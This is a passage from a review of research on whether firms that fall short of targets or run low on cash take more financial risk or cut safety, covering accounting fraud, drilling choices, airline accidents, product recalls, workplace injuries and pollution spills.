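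Individual responses vary widely around the averages. When 289 participants each made decisions at five levels of shortfall, only about 19% took steadily more risk as the shortfall grew from slight to substantial. A third took more risk at first and then less, which Ref and colleagues attribute to managers shifting their attention from the target to the firm's survival. Another 15% took less risk at first and then more, 8% took steadily less, and the remaining quarter fitted none of these patterns.

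Real firms also need the means to take a risk. Ref and colleagues concluded that firms take the most risk when they are moderately below target, because firms further below are more willing to gamble but less able to. The hurricane study by Aretz and colleagues found a similar peak in risk-taking at moderate distress.

A firm can also miss its targets because it set them too high. *Stretch goals and the distribution of organizational performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) found that very ambitious goals did not improve performance on average. These goals left large gaps between targets and results, which made people more willing to take risks and less committed to the goals.

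These experiments concern only outcome risk. A manager who moves a third of the budget into a risky project may be no more willing to hide a defect, so evidence on compliance and safety has to come from companies that regulators or courts caught.

### False accounts and unsafe factories

Harris and Bromiley (2007), in *Incentives to Cheat*, studied American companies that had to correct their published accounts because of accounting irregularities. A government watchdog identified 919 such corrections between January 1997 and June 2002. In an earlier version, *Financial Misrepresentation, Executive Compensation, and Firm Performance* (2005), they matched 435 of the companies with 435 others in the same industries with similar sales.

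Companies were more likely to misstate their accounts the further their performance was below their industry's average. Over five years, about 9% of companies were caught misrepresenting their finances, according to INFORMS, which published the 2007 article. For a company whose return on assets was 50 points below the industry average, the probability was over 40%. Falling further below their own past results had no significant effect.

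This evidence supports the theory less than it appears to. A company 50 points below its industry is usually losing a large part of its assets every year, so it is probably in financial distress as well as below target. Its owners may be gambling with their lenders' money, which would produce the same pattern. Only about one in ten of the corrections involved fraud or illegal practices, and others came from mistakes or aggressive accounting. Errors and fraud may also be caught more often at collapsing companies, because they attract the attention of auditors and lawyers.

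Wiengarten and colleagues examined misconduct more closely related to safety risk. They identified 187 cases in which private British manufacturers were found in breach of environmental or workplace safety law between 2008 and 2012, and matched each with a manufacturer in the same industry that had similar sales and no breach. The breaches were serious. In 2017–18, for example, British firms reported 70,062 workplace accidents and the safety regulator issued 11,522 enforcement notices, but prosecutors won convictions against only 493 firms.

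Firms were more likely to commit a breach the further they fell below either benchmark. Each extra 0.1 point of shortfall in return on assets raised the estimated likelihood by about 1%. At companies with several sites, however, breaches did not rise with the shortfall. Among firms below target, those with spare production capacity were more likely to break the rules, while those with extra inventory were less likely to, as the theory predicts if managers cut waste before they cut safety.

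The pattern is much weaker in the simple counts. Of the 187 firms with a breach, 55 were below both benchmarks, compared with 48 of the firms without one. The result therefore depends on how far firms were from the benchmarks and on statistical adjustments for size, wages and other characteristics, which makes it weaker evidence than a plain difference between the two groups would have been.

### Pay that rewards only success

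Managers' pay may affect how much risk they accept. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The holder profits if the share price rises above that price, but loses no more from a large fall below it than from a small one. A chief executive paid mostly in options therefore has a reason to prefer wide swings in the share price, much like the owners of an indebted firm.

Harris and Bromiley found that raising options from none to 100% of pay more than doubled the probability of misreporting. Most of the increase came when options exceeded 76% of total pay, a level that a third of the companies had reached. Bonuses had no significant effect. They were also much smaller, averaging $350,000 compared with $5.7 million for option grants.

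*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options also went on to have more product recalls. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives. The likelier explanation is that options encourage speed and growth at the expense of checking, since a chief executive does not personally choose to sell a faulty product to raise the share price.

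Options do not seem to make firms react more strongly to a missed target. In *Unfinished business*, studies that accounted for executives' options, bonuses or shareholdings found about the same response to shortfalls as studies that did not. The comparison is crude because it gives little information about how much executives were paid in options, but it suggests that heavy option pay adds risk whether or not a firm is behind.

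### Firms that break rules while doing well

Mishina and co-authors reported in 2010 that companies performing above their targets were more likely to act illegally, and offered two explanations. Managers may become arrogant and believe that nobody will catch them, or they may expect results to drop and break the law to prevent the loss. The researchers could not determine which explanation was right.

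Wiengarten and colleagues also found more breaches among firms above target. The increase was steepest for firms that outperformed their industry, where each extra 0.1 point of return on assets raised the estimated likelihood of a breach by about 1.3%. They tried to separate arrogance from fear by looking at spare resources. A frightened manager with spare inventory or staff could use those first, so fear should lead to fewer breaches in firms with more to spare. Spare resources made a significant difference in only two of six tests, and in opposite directions. They therefore favour arrogance as the explanation, although company accounts don't show what managers were thinking.

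The strongest objection to these findings is that a firm's real target may be higher than researchers calculate. Harris and Bromiley were surprised to find that companies far above their own past results were also more likely to misreport. If return on assets had jumped by 40 points in a year, the probability of misreporting over the next five years was over 35%. They suspect that investors and managers quickly come to expect such results every year. If so, a company that had an exceptional year partly through luck will probably fall short of expectations, even though it appears to be far ahead.

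Defenders of the theory could use this reply to explain away almost any contrary evidence. Whenever a successful firm broke the law, they could say that its managers had privately aimed higher. Prospect theory has the same weakness, because following a costly rule can count as either a sure loss or the normal state of affairs, depending on the reference point. A convincing test would need targets that firms had announced in advance.

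Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant rise in bribery among companies above target, even in competitive industries. They argue that successful firms have more reputation to lose and no urgent problem to solve. The disagreement may come partly from the kinds of misconduct involved. A manager must decide to pay a bribe, whereas a busy, growing firm can drift into a safety breach by running its machines harder, without any arrogance.

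### How strongly firms respond on average

Researchers have pooled hundreds of studies to estimate how firms respond on average to missing a target. *Self-Assessment Versus Self-Improvement Motives* (Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler) combined 99 studies with about 1.8 million annual observations. Below the peer benchmark, the correlation between performance and the firm's response was −0.084, so firms further below tended to do slightly more in response. Above the benchmark, the correlation was 0.007, too small to distinguish from zero. *Unfinished business* pooled 205 studies and found a correlation of −0.076 below target and no significant effect above it. The two reviews draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

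These correlations are weak. Suppose half the firms in a group had a large shortfall and half of the group changed strategy. A correlation of this size would mean that about 54% of the firms with a large shortfall changed strategy, compared with 46% of the others. Many of the responses in these studies were legal decisions such as new products, acquisitions or research spending, so the averages are weak evidence about safety.

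The results varied widely between studies. Blettner and colleagues estimate that the true correlation below target lies between −0.34 and 0.17 in most settings, so in some settings firms do less as the shortfall grows. *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, which pooled 156 studies, found average effects from −0.106 to 0.055 depending on factors such as the firm's age, its ownership and how turbulent its market was. One possible reason is that managers who fear for their firm's survival become more cautious, and another is that managers avoid the problem by comparing their firm with weaker ones. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, noted that researchers had predicted both more and less risk-taking below target.

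Whom a firm compares itself with also matters. Blettner and colleagues found a correlation of −0.098 when the benchmark was a group of similar firms, such as direct rivals or companies of the same size, and −0.001 when it was the best performers in the industry. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on only seven estimates. One plausible explanation for the difference is that most firms trail the industry's best, so their managers may not see that gap as a problem to solve. A small car maker might look for a quick fix after its closest rival overtook it, but feel little pressure from having always sold far fewer cars than the market leader.

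## Why firms in trouble may become more cautious

Some managers who miss a target cut back, stop experimenting and wait for better times instead of looking for a quick fix. In 1981, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed that individuals, groups and organisations tend to respond to threats this way, which is known as threat rigidity. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company that was reducing its staff, describe a threat as an outside event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests.

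According to Psych Safety's summary of the 1981 paper *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, people under threat take in less information from fewer sources, while control passes to a smaller group nearer the top. Both changes push an organisation towards whatever it has practised most. Suppose a maker of medical devices loses its biggest customer. The board takes over decisions that product managers used to make, cancels two experimental devices and tells the factory to carry on as usual. The firm's outcome risk falls, but its safety risk depends on the factory's existing habits. A factory that has always inspected every device will keep doing so, but if it has always shipped first and dealt with complaints later, that will continue too, and a technician's warning about a new defect is less likely to reach the few people who now decide.

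Threat rigidity is better established as an idea than as a prediction. Staw and his co-authors based the theory on earlier research, including laboratory experiments on stress, and collected no new data. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research since then and finds that scholars often strayed from the theory's assumptions and did little to develop it. It calls for future work to establish which threats produce rigid responses. Until that is known, researchers can interpret almost any inaction by a firm in trouble as rigidity.

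### When attention moves from the target to survival

James March and Zur Shapira offered a more precise account in 1987 and 1992, which Audia and Greve summarise and extend. In their account, managers have two reference points, the target and the survival point, which is the level of performance at which the firm would fail. When profit drops further, a manager watching the target sees a wider gap to close and takes more risk, while a manager watching the survival point sees the firm moving closer to failure and takes less.

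Audia and Greve suggest that managers watch whichever is closer, their performance target or failure. Suppose a large firm aims for a 10% return and would fail at −10%. At a return of 6%, it is 4 points from its target and 16 from failure, so its managers focus on the target. They shift their attention to survival only when the return drops below zero. A small firm with the same target but few reserves might fail at 4%. At a return of 6%, it is only 2 points from failure, so its managers already worry about survival.

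This makes the graph of risk-taking against performance hump-shaped. Firms comfortably above their target take little risk. Risk-taking rises as performance falls below the target, peaks where failure starts to seem nearer than the target, and then declines as failure approaches. The hump is narrower for small firms because they have less room between target and failure.

The downward part of the curve depends on the assumption that playing safe will keep the firm alive. A shipyard that can survive a bad year by repairing old ships should avoid borrowing to build a new dock. But if a firm will run out of money in six months unless something changes, a manager who cares only about survival should gamble. The disagreement over whether trouble makes firms cautious or reckless is therefore partly about whether a typical struggling firm can expect to recover by playing safe.

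Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, tested the role of attention in four randomised experiments. In the first, people who focused on the target chose the risky option more often when they were below it than above it, which prospect theory also predicts. The experiment by Ref, Hu and colleagues comes closer to showing the hump, but only in a third of participants.

### Why a distressed firm may be unable to gamble

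Managers who want to take risks may be unable to. Covenants restrain a firm that has broken them, and short-term debt also restrains firms that have complied. A company that has borrowed for ten years can start a risky project and keep the money until it knows the result, but one whose loans fall due in three months must persuade its lenders to renew them while the project is still under way. Managers may also fear for their jobs, and a firm that hopes to borrow again needs to protect its reputation with lenders. Finally, most risky projects require money up front, so a firm with no cash and no credit cannot start them.

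Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, tested whether restraints like these outweigh the incentive to take risks with lenders' money. The study covers 184 listed American oil and gas companies from 1997 to 2010. These companies publish how much they spend on two kinds of drilling. Exploratory wells look for oil or gas in a new place, and 26.4% of them were unsuccessful. Development wells tap a reservoir already known to be productive, and only 4.3% were unsuccessful. Gilje measured risk as the share of a company's investment spent on exploration, including the purchase of unproven land. The average share was 32%.

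Exploration should attract the owners of an indebted company. In 27% of the annual observations, companies found reserves worth less than they had spent on exploring, but in 13% they found reserves worth ten times what they had spent. A well takes one to a few months to drill, so a big discovery could arrive in time to save the company, whereas a research project begun in a crisis would probably finish too late.

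Companies nevertheless explored less as their debts grew. When a company was in the most indebted quarter of the sample, its exploration share was lower by about a fifth of the average. In the year before a bankruptcy it was lower by about a quarter, although there were only 16 bankruptcies. It is unclear whether debt caused the decline, because a company that already plans to drill safe wells may feel able to borrow more.

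### Oil companies after a price collapse

To separate cause from effect, Gilje used two collapses in energy prices. In January 1998, oil futures for that December traded at $18.56 a barrel, but the actual price was $11.35. In January 2008, futures for that December traded at $94.05, but the actual price was $41.12. Gas prices also fell short of expectations, but by much less, so two companies with the same debts could end up in very different financial positions, depending on how much of their reserves was oil.

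Gilje calculated how much the price changes alone had raised each company's debts relative to its assets, ignoring anything managers did in response. Gilje then compared the quarter of companies that came out most indebted, the hard-hit group, with companies that had owed similar amounts beforehand. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% in the hard-hit group and from 4% to 18% in the comparison group.

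In Gilje's 2015 draft, the exploration share fell by 9 to 24 percentage points more at the hard-hit companies between the year before each price collapse and the year after it, depending on the comparison group and statistical adjustments. Even the low end is more than a quarter of the average share. Both groups invested similar amounts in total afterwards, so the hard-hit companies had moved their spending to safer wells rather than simply run out of money. Gilje found no such difference between the two groups around 2001 or 2005, when there was no price collapse.

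The drop was larger at companies whose lenders had more influence over them. The table shows the drop in the exploration share, in percentage points, relative to similar companies that the price collapse hit less hard.

| Feature of the company's debt | Fall where the feature was stronger | Fall where it was weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Short repayment dates | 31 | 9 |
| Bank loans | 27 | 12 |
| Strict covenants | 20 | 13 |
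| Number of covenants | 29 | 11 |

The gap for strict covenants is small, and each comparison rests on a few dozen companies. Companies also choose their own loans, so those that borrow from banks may already be more careful. Still, all four comparisons point the same way. None of the loans limited exploration, but lenders seem to have influenced drilling indirectly, because a run of dry wells could make a company that was close to breaking a covenant break it. Lenders do set explicit limits on some other risks. *Risk Hedging and Loan Covenants* (Babenko, 2024) found terms on hedging, which protects a producer against price falls, in more than 85% of a sample of American oil and gas loan agreements.

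Gilje's result looks inconsistent with the hurricane study, in which moderately distressed firms took more risk. The companies with an estimated 44% chance of default may already have been past the level of distress at which risk-taking peaks. But that would not explain why Gilje also found no rise in exploration among companies with moderate debts. Their exploration share was slightly lower than that of the least indebted companies, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Lenders may have watched oil companies closely at every stage of distress.

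Safer drilling also does not prove that indebted companies made careful decisions. In *Drilling and Debt*, Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy (2020) examined individual projects at 69 oil and gas companies and found that the heavily indebted ones finished projects early, at the expense of long-run returns, especially before they renegotiated their debts. Firms may also shift risk to activities that a study of drilling cannot capture. Chen and Duchin examine firms' financial investments, noting that earlier studies looked only at real investments, such as wells and factories.

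All of this concerns outcome risk, since a dry well costs the company money and harms nobody else. The restraints that stop a company from drilling in a new place may not stop it from skipping an inspection, which saves cash, needs no financing and breaks no financial covenant. The saving even helps the company comply with a covenant that requires a certain level of earnings. A lender's control could therefore reduce outcome risk while increasing safety risk.

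### Small and large shipbuilders

Audia and Greve reviewed the research on performance below target and found only six studies that showed an effect on firms' risk-taking. Four found that firms took more risk, and two found that they took less, although both had predicted more. Audia and Greve suspected that the effect depended on a firm's size, because a bad year that a large firm can absorb may put a small one out of business.

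They tested this using data on 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, the smallest with 538 employees and the largest, Mitsubishi, with 78,104. The risk they studied was factory expansion. Demand for ships swings widely, shipyard machinery is hard to sell, and the firms had promised their workers lifetime employment, so a shipbuilder that expanded at the wrong time could not easily undo it.

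On average, spending on machinery did not change significantly as a firm's return on equity (its profit as a share of the owners' investment) fell below its own past level. But small and large firms responded in opposite ways. The estimates imply that a further drop of 10 points left the smallest shipbuilder with about 7% less machinery than it would otherwise have had, and the largest with about 30% more. The response changed from caution to risk at roughly 1,600 employees for machinery and 6,600 for a broader measure of expansion. When Audia and Greve used return on assets instead, small firms still became more cautious, but the largest firms' response on the broader measure could not be distinguished from chance.

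Lack of cash does not fully explain the difference between small and large firms, because Audia and Greve allowed for each firm's cash flow. They also found that expansion increased debts and the share of cash spent on interest at small firms but not at large ones. The managers of small shipbuilders were therefore right to see expansion as more dangerous for their firms. These opposite responses may help explain why reviews that pool hundreds of studies find such weak average effects.

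The study covered only eleven firms in one industry, which is a narrow basis for a general rule. The shipbuilders responded when they fell below their own past results, but falling below the industry average had no significant effect on expansion. The study is therefore good evidence that size affects how managers respond to a bad year, but weak evidence about how they respond to a rival's success. It also did not measure safety. A small yard that puts off buying new machinery avoids a financial risk, but it might be keeping its workers on older and more dangerous equipment.

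### Leaders and followers on a quiz show

A company that trails its rivals usually also differs from the leader in size, debts and lenders. The American quiz show Jeopardy! removes those differences. Before the final question, each contestant bets any part of their score, winning that amount if they answer correctly and losing it if they don't. In *The Liability of Leading*, Elizabeth Boyle and Zur Shapira studied these bets in the show's Tournament of Champions.

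In the tournament's first round, the four losers with the highest scores also advanced to the semi-finals. HuffPost (2011) reported that Boyle and Shapira examined 55 games from 1990 to 2001 and calculated that a contestant who finished with $8,000 had an 80% chance of qualifying without winning, while one who finished with $9,300 was almost certain to qualify. Contestants knew roughly what these thresholds were.

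More than half of the leaders bet to win anyway, and 56% of those who did were knocked out, but that figure means little without the rate for leaders who bet cautiously. Leaders who already had $9,300 or more provide better evidence. A bet could only reduce their chance of qualifying, yet 43% of them still made one. Boyle told HuffPost that leaders took excessive risks much more often than followers did. Boyle and Shapira conclude that leaders concentrate on staying first, while followers' attention shifts between winning and survival.

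In one game in 2001, the leader had $7,800 and the rival in second place had $7,000. The leader staked $6,201, enough to finish $1 ahead if the rival staked everything and both answered correctly. The rival staked only $1,000, aiming for the $8,000 threshold. Both answered incorrectly, and the rival won by $6,000 to $1,599. The leader would have won by staking $200, enough to reach the same threshold.

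This result conflicts with the models of research races and with the weightlifting data, in which leaders mostly played safe. Part of the reason may be that a quiz leader has to bet heavily to stay in front, because a rival who doubles their own score on one question can overtake a leader who bets nothing. A leading firm would face the same problem if a rival could overtake it with a single product.

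Evidence from a quiz show can establish that capable people will risk an almost certain place in the next round to stay first, but not how often companies take similar risks to stay ahead. A contestant decides alone in a few minutes, may value winning on television for its own sake, and endangers nobody else. A chief executive who wants to rush a product to stay ahead has engineers, lawyers and a board who can object.

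### Four points in dispute

Some people expect firms that fall behind to gamble, others expect missed targets to lead to risky fixes, and others expect trouble to make firms cautious. They disagree on four points that evidence from real industries can test.

If owners gamble because others pay for the losses, safety should suffer most where the victims are strangers, as with pollution, and least where an accident would drive away the firm's own customers, as with an airline crash. A cautious manager would also protect the firm first, and might neglect dangers that threaten only outsiders. But a manager desperate to hit this year's target might neglect safety even where the firm would pay for an accident later.

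A firm's position may matter less than how competitive the whole market is. The race models mostly predict that followers take more risk than leaders, but falling prices put both under pressure. If safety then deteriorates as much at leading firms as at trailing ones, being behind is not the cause.

Ambition could also cause the risk-taking that researchers attribute to a performance shortfall. A profitable company that wants to become the biggest in its industry may be outperforming all its past results and in no danger of failure, so fear would not make it cautious. Its risk-taking would clearly be a response to a shortfall only if it had announced a higher target beforehand.

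The three views differ most about firms that are close to failure. The owners of an indebted firm gain most from a gamble when the firm is close to bankruptcy, and prospect theory implies that risk-taking keeps rising as the shortfall grows. If managers turn their attention to survival, or lenders take control, risk-taking should peak earlier and then fall. Banks are a useful test because some make riskier loans when they are close to failure, while others cut their lending and pay down debt.

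## Safety when money is short: airlines, recalls, workplaces and pollution

The heavily indebted oil companies in Gilje's study moved their spending to financially safer wells, which suited their lenders. Lenders have much less reason to care whether a well pollutes the air or injures a worker. If firms in trouble cut only the risks their lenders watch, they should become safer for creditors but more dangerous for passengers, workers and neighbours.

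### Saving cash now and causing harm later

Skimping means cutting maintenance, training or inspection in a way that saves cash now and causes harm later. A factory might keep lifting heavy loads with a worn steel cable, or send its safety committee members back to the production line. Safety spending can be large. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, report that Patterson-UTI, an American drilling company, estimated that it spent $150 million, or 7% of its total income, on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010.

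A firm that skimps on safety skips an inspection because it is short of cash and borrowing is expensive, even though it may expect to pay for any accident itself. This can look the same from the outside as gambling with the lenders' money, where a firm skips the inspection because somebody else would pay for much of the accident.

Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, describe skimping with a simple model. A firm divides its money between production and preventing spills, and has to raise some of that money from outside. It keeps spending on prevention until

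−P′(M) × S = 1 + C′(E)

Here M is the firm's spending on prevention, P(M) is the resulting chance of a spill, and S is what a spill would cost the firm. E is the money it raises from outside, and C(E) is the extra cost of raising it. The left side is the expected saving from one more dollar of prevention, and the right side is what that dollar costs the firm.

Suppose that one more dollar spent on checking valves would prevent $1.20 of expected spill costs. A firm that can raise the dollar at a total cost of $1.05 will spend it, but a firm that has to pay $1.40 won't, even though the check is worth more than a dollar. In this model, spills increase when cash runs short, even though no firm goes bankrupt or passes a loss to a lender. Spills also increase when production becomes more profitable, because a fast-growing firm with limited cash then moves money from prevention to production.

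In *Running on Empty?* (2011), Matsa found that supermarkets that took on heavy debt ran out of goods more often, apparently because they were saving cash for their debt payments. Empty shelves endanger nobody, but they lose the shop sales and perhaps customers. Gambling is a poor explanation for this skimping, because it creates no risk of a rare disaster whose cost the owners could leave to their lenders.

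The gambling argument does not always predict carelessness, even for firms close to bankruptcy. If a failing company saves money on prevention, much of the saving may go to its lenders, so the owners gain little by being careless. In a 1990 model by Beard, cited by Cohn and Deryugina, possible bankruptcy can therefore make firms either more or less careful.

### Profits and airline accidents

Airlines are a good place to look for skimping on safety because US regulators have recorded their accidents and finances for decades. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. The study counted an event as an accident if it caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. The average airline had 1.3 accidents a year and a fatal one about every six years.

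Rose used a statistical model for counts of rare events to predict each airline's accidents from its number of flights, their average length, the share that were international, the airline's experience and its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs). Because an accident is expensive and can lower that year's margin, Rose used the margin from the year before.

An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42 for an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s. If margins had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence. The estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. Having managers who are bad at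 both making money and preventing accidents would not explain why the same airline had more accidents after its worse years. In a later survey, *Fear of Flying?* (1991), Rose estimated that a margin 5 points higher reduced accidents by about 5% and fatal accidents by more than 15%.

The link was strongest at small airlines. Among the 15 with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, each extra percentage point of margin went with 2% to 3% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect among the six largest, which included American, Delta and United. Because accidents are so rare, this difference could be chance, so Rose also examined incidents, which are hazards such as near-collisions that did not end in an accident. These were nearly thirty times as common. From 1981 to 1986, an extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2% to 3% fewer at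 medium-sized ones, but slightly more at the largest.

Airlines report many incidents themselves, so differences in reporting could bias the comparison. If struggling small airlines left some incidents unreported, the true link between low profit and danger would be stronger than estimated. At the largest airlines, higher profits might simply pay for more thorough reporting.

Rose suggests that large airlines may have easier access to money, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, may watch them more closely. Both explanations are consistent with airlines skimping on safety when money is short, since a firm that can borrow needs to cut less in a bad year, and a regulator can forbid some of the remaining cuts. The data were not enough to distinguish the effect of a cash shortage from the incentives of near-bankruptcy or a weaker interest in reputation.

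Stronger competition across the whole airline industry had no obvious effect on safety. When the United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, many people feared that price competition would force airlines to cut corners. According to Rose's 1991 survey, accidents per million flights fell by 54% between the ten years before deregulation and the ten years after it. Accidents that began with equipment failure, the kind that neglected maintenance would cause, fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Flying had been getting safer for decades, and it continued to do so at about the same pace.

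New airlines that entered the market had one passenger death per 870,000 flights, compared with one per 11.8 million at established airlines, but those figures rest on three fatal crashes among the new airlines. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) used more years of data and found that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978, so the early reassurance may have been premature.

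### Accidents near the profit target

Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, found instead that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its financial target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. His study covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, which had 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a plane struck by a baggage cart. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's results were above or below the target. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

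Madsen's explanation is that people take risks to reach a goal, often without realising it. An airline slightly short of its target can still reach it by delaying a repair or turning planes around faster. If it is far short, those savings will not be enough, and its managers may focus on survival instead.

Part of the conflict between Rose's and Madsen's results disappears because Rose measured how profitable an airline was, while Madsen measured how far its profitability was from its target. Suppose one airline earns a margin of 1% every year, while another usually earns 10% but earned 4% this year. Rose's results imply that the first has more accidents because it is less profitable. Madsen's results imply the same because the first is exactly on target while the second is far below.

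However, Rose also found more accidents when an airline was doing worse than its own average, whereas Madsen found fewer when it was doing much worse. One possible reason is that Rose fitted a single slope, which cannot show accidents peaking at ordinary profits. Suppose an airline has 4 accidents per million departures in ordinary years and 2 in both very good and very bad years. With five ordinary years, four very good ones and one very bad one, a straight line through all ten slopes downwards, so higher profit appears to make the airline safer at every profit level. It is uncertain whether this happened in Rose's data, and airlines may also have changed between the two periods.

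Gaba and Greve (2019) studied how airlines respond to accidents, using worldwide records of aircraft sales and of hull losses, accidents that leave an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. Among airlines with good safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after a hull loss, compared with 29% for those with high profits, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*. Among airlines with poor safety records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell. Low-profit airlines were also the most inclined to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was at its worst.

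Gaba and Greve's explanation is that a weak airline may not survive a scandal that a prosperous one could. Replacing aircraft is an expensive response, because airlines sell the old ones at a discount and pay a premium for the new. Part of the increase in aircraft sales could still have another cause, such as a weak airline shrinking because passengers stayed away after the crash.

Their finding is compatible with Rose's because the two concern different decisions. Senior managers choose the fleet, knowing that journalists and passengers will notice. Many lower-ranking managers decide how long to train a mechanic or when to replace a part, and outsiders rarely find out. A struggling airline may therefore have more accidents and also respond more strongly to each one. Gaba and Greve accept that airlines with low margins tend to have worse safety records, and suggest that senior managers may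 sell aircraft partly to make up for dangerous cost-cutting elsewhere.

Evidence from US airlines supports the idea that a shortage of money reduces safety. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) found that accidents and incidents increased with fuel prices, short-term interest rates and stock market volatility. Fuel makes up 20% to 30% of an airline's operating costs. Stamolampros then tested whether managers' decisions or unhappy staff were responsible, using safety violations to measure managers' decisions and employees' online reviews to measure staff unhappiness. The results pointed to managers' decisions, although both measures are crude.

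Phillips and Sertsios, in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that airlines in financial distress lost more luggage and ran late more often, but that service improved once they were in bankruptcy. A bankrupt American airline can keep flying while it suspends payments on many of its old debts, so the improvement fits the idea that distressed airlines had lacked the cash to spend on quality.

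### Debt and product recalls

In a study covering many industries, Kini and colleagues (2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher estimated chance of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more recalls and more severe ones. They found the same pattern when they used sudden losses of cash as natural experiments. These estimates may be too low, because a company that is short of money may also find and report fewer of its defects.

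An earlier working paper, *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013), examined 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods that listed companies announced between 2006 and 2010. Recalls were again associated with higher debt, which the researchers explain using a 1991 theory by Maksimovic and Titman. In that theory, a firm close to bankruptcy lowers the quality of its products to avoid failing immediately, even though it will lose customers later.

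Suppose a toy maker can save 3 million this year by inspecting less, but will lose 5 million in profit next year when customers notice. If it is certain to survive until then, it makes more money by keeping its inspections. If it has only an even chance of surviving, its expected loss falls to 2.5 million, so inspecting less is more profitable. If it needs the 3 million to survive, it has even more reason to inspect less.

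Recalls are normally expensive enough to deter a healthy company from risking one. In the 2013 working paper, the recalling company's shares fell 1.72% over the eleven trading days around the announcement, an average loss of about $286 million. Its sales also fell over the next two years relative to those of similar companies. Competitors' share prices fell slightly too, on average.

In the same working paper, companies with a larger market share were more likely to recall products, which does not fit the idea that trailing firms are more dangerous. Kini and colleagues attribute this to market power, since customers with few alternatives will accept lower quality. Big companies may also have more recalls because they sell more designs. Recalls were also more common where the chief executive earned much more than the next layer of managers, which gives those managers more to gain from promotion.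 But pay that rewarded chief executives for volatile share prices generally made no significant difference, whereas Wowak and colleagues found that option pay increased recalls.

### Injured workers

Cohn and Wardlaw tested whether workers are safer when their employer has money, using the injury records that American employers supply to the government. The records covered 25,380 workplaces of 2,251 listed companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debts rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Both increases are larger than existing estimates of how much a safety inspection that ends in a fine reduces injuries.

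These figures compare each workplace with itself in different years, so a dangerous trade or an old building would not explain them. The timing also suggests that debt came first. Injuries were more common after high debt in either of the previous two years, but they did not predict later debt, as they should have if injuries were driving companies into debt. The evidence on cash was weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when each workplace was compared with itself over time.

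Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injuries fell at companies that had foreign profits.
- In 2007 and 2008, credit markets froze, and companies with a lot of debt falling due could not easily replace it. Their injuries rose.
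- Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008. Injuries fell in the non-oil businesses of companies that also produced oil.

The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8% to 12%. All three tests have flaws. In the second, injury rates at the two groups of companies were already moving differently before the crisis, and the third includes only 19 oil companies. However, a cause other than cash flow would have to produce the same pattern in all three tests to explain the results, and each event affected largely different companies.

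Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury reduced a company's value by about $99,000, through higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and other costs. The estimate rests on several rough assumptions, but if it is even approximately right, many of the cuts hurt shareholders too. A firm that makes such cuts is more likely to be short of cash than to be gambling profitably at its lenders' expense.

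An earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that cause injuries without breaking a rule. An indebted factory might keep every machine guard in place, because inspectors check for them, but halve the time it spends on training.

### Oil wells and the neighbours

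People who live beside a refinery cannot move away as easily as workers can leave a dangerous employer or passengers can choose another airline. Cohn and Deryugina examined reported spills of oil and other hazardous materials in the United States, which number about 30,000 a year. A company whose cash flow was one standard deviation higher had about 2% fewer spills that year and about 3% fewer the next.

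The pattern of causes fits well with companies skimping on safety when cash is short. Spills caused by human error were more closely linked to the current year's cash flow, and spills caused by equipment failure to the previous year's. An overworked or badly trained employee can make a mistake within weeks, while a neglected pump may take a year to fail. As expected, spills fell in the second and third years after the 2004 tax holiday and rose in the second and third years after the credit freeze. Spills also rose with sales growth, as the model predicts for companies that put their money into expansion.

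Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, argue that oil and gas companies in financial distress pollute partly as a gamble. They studied 78,044 wells that 78 listed companies drilled in the United States between 2012 and 2022. They used satellites that detect heat at night to identify wells that were flaring (burning off gas), and a public register to identify the toxic chemicals companies used in fracking. Fewer than a third of the wells polluted in either way.

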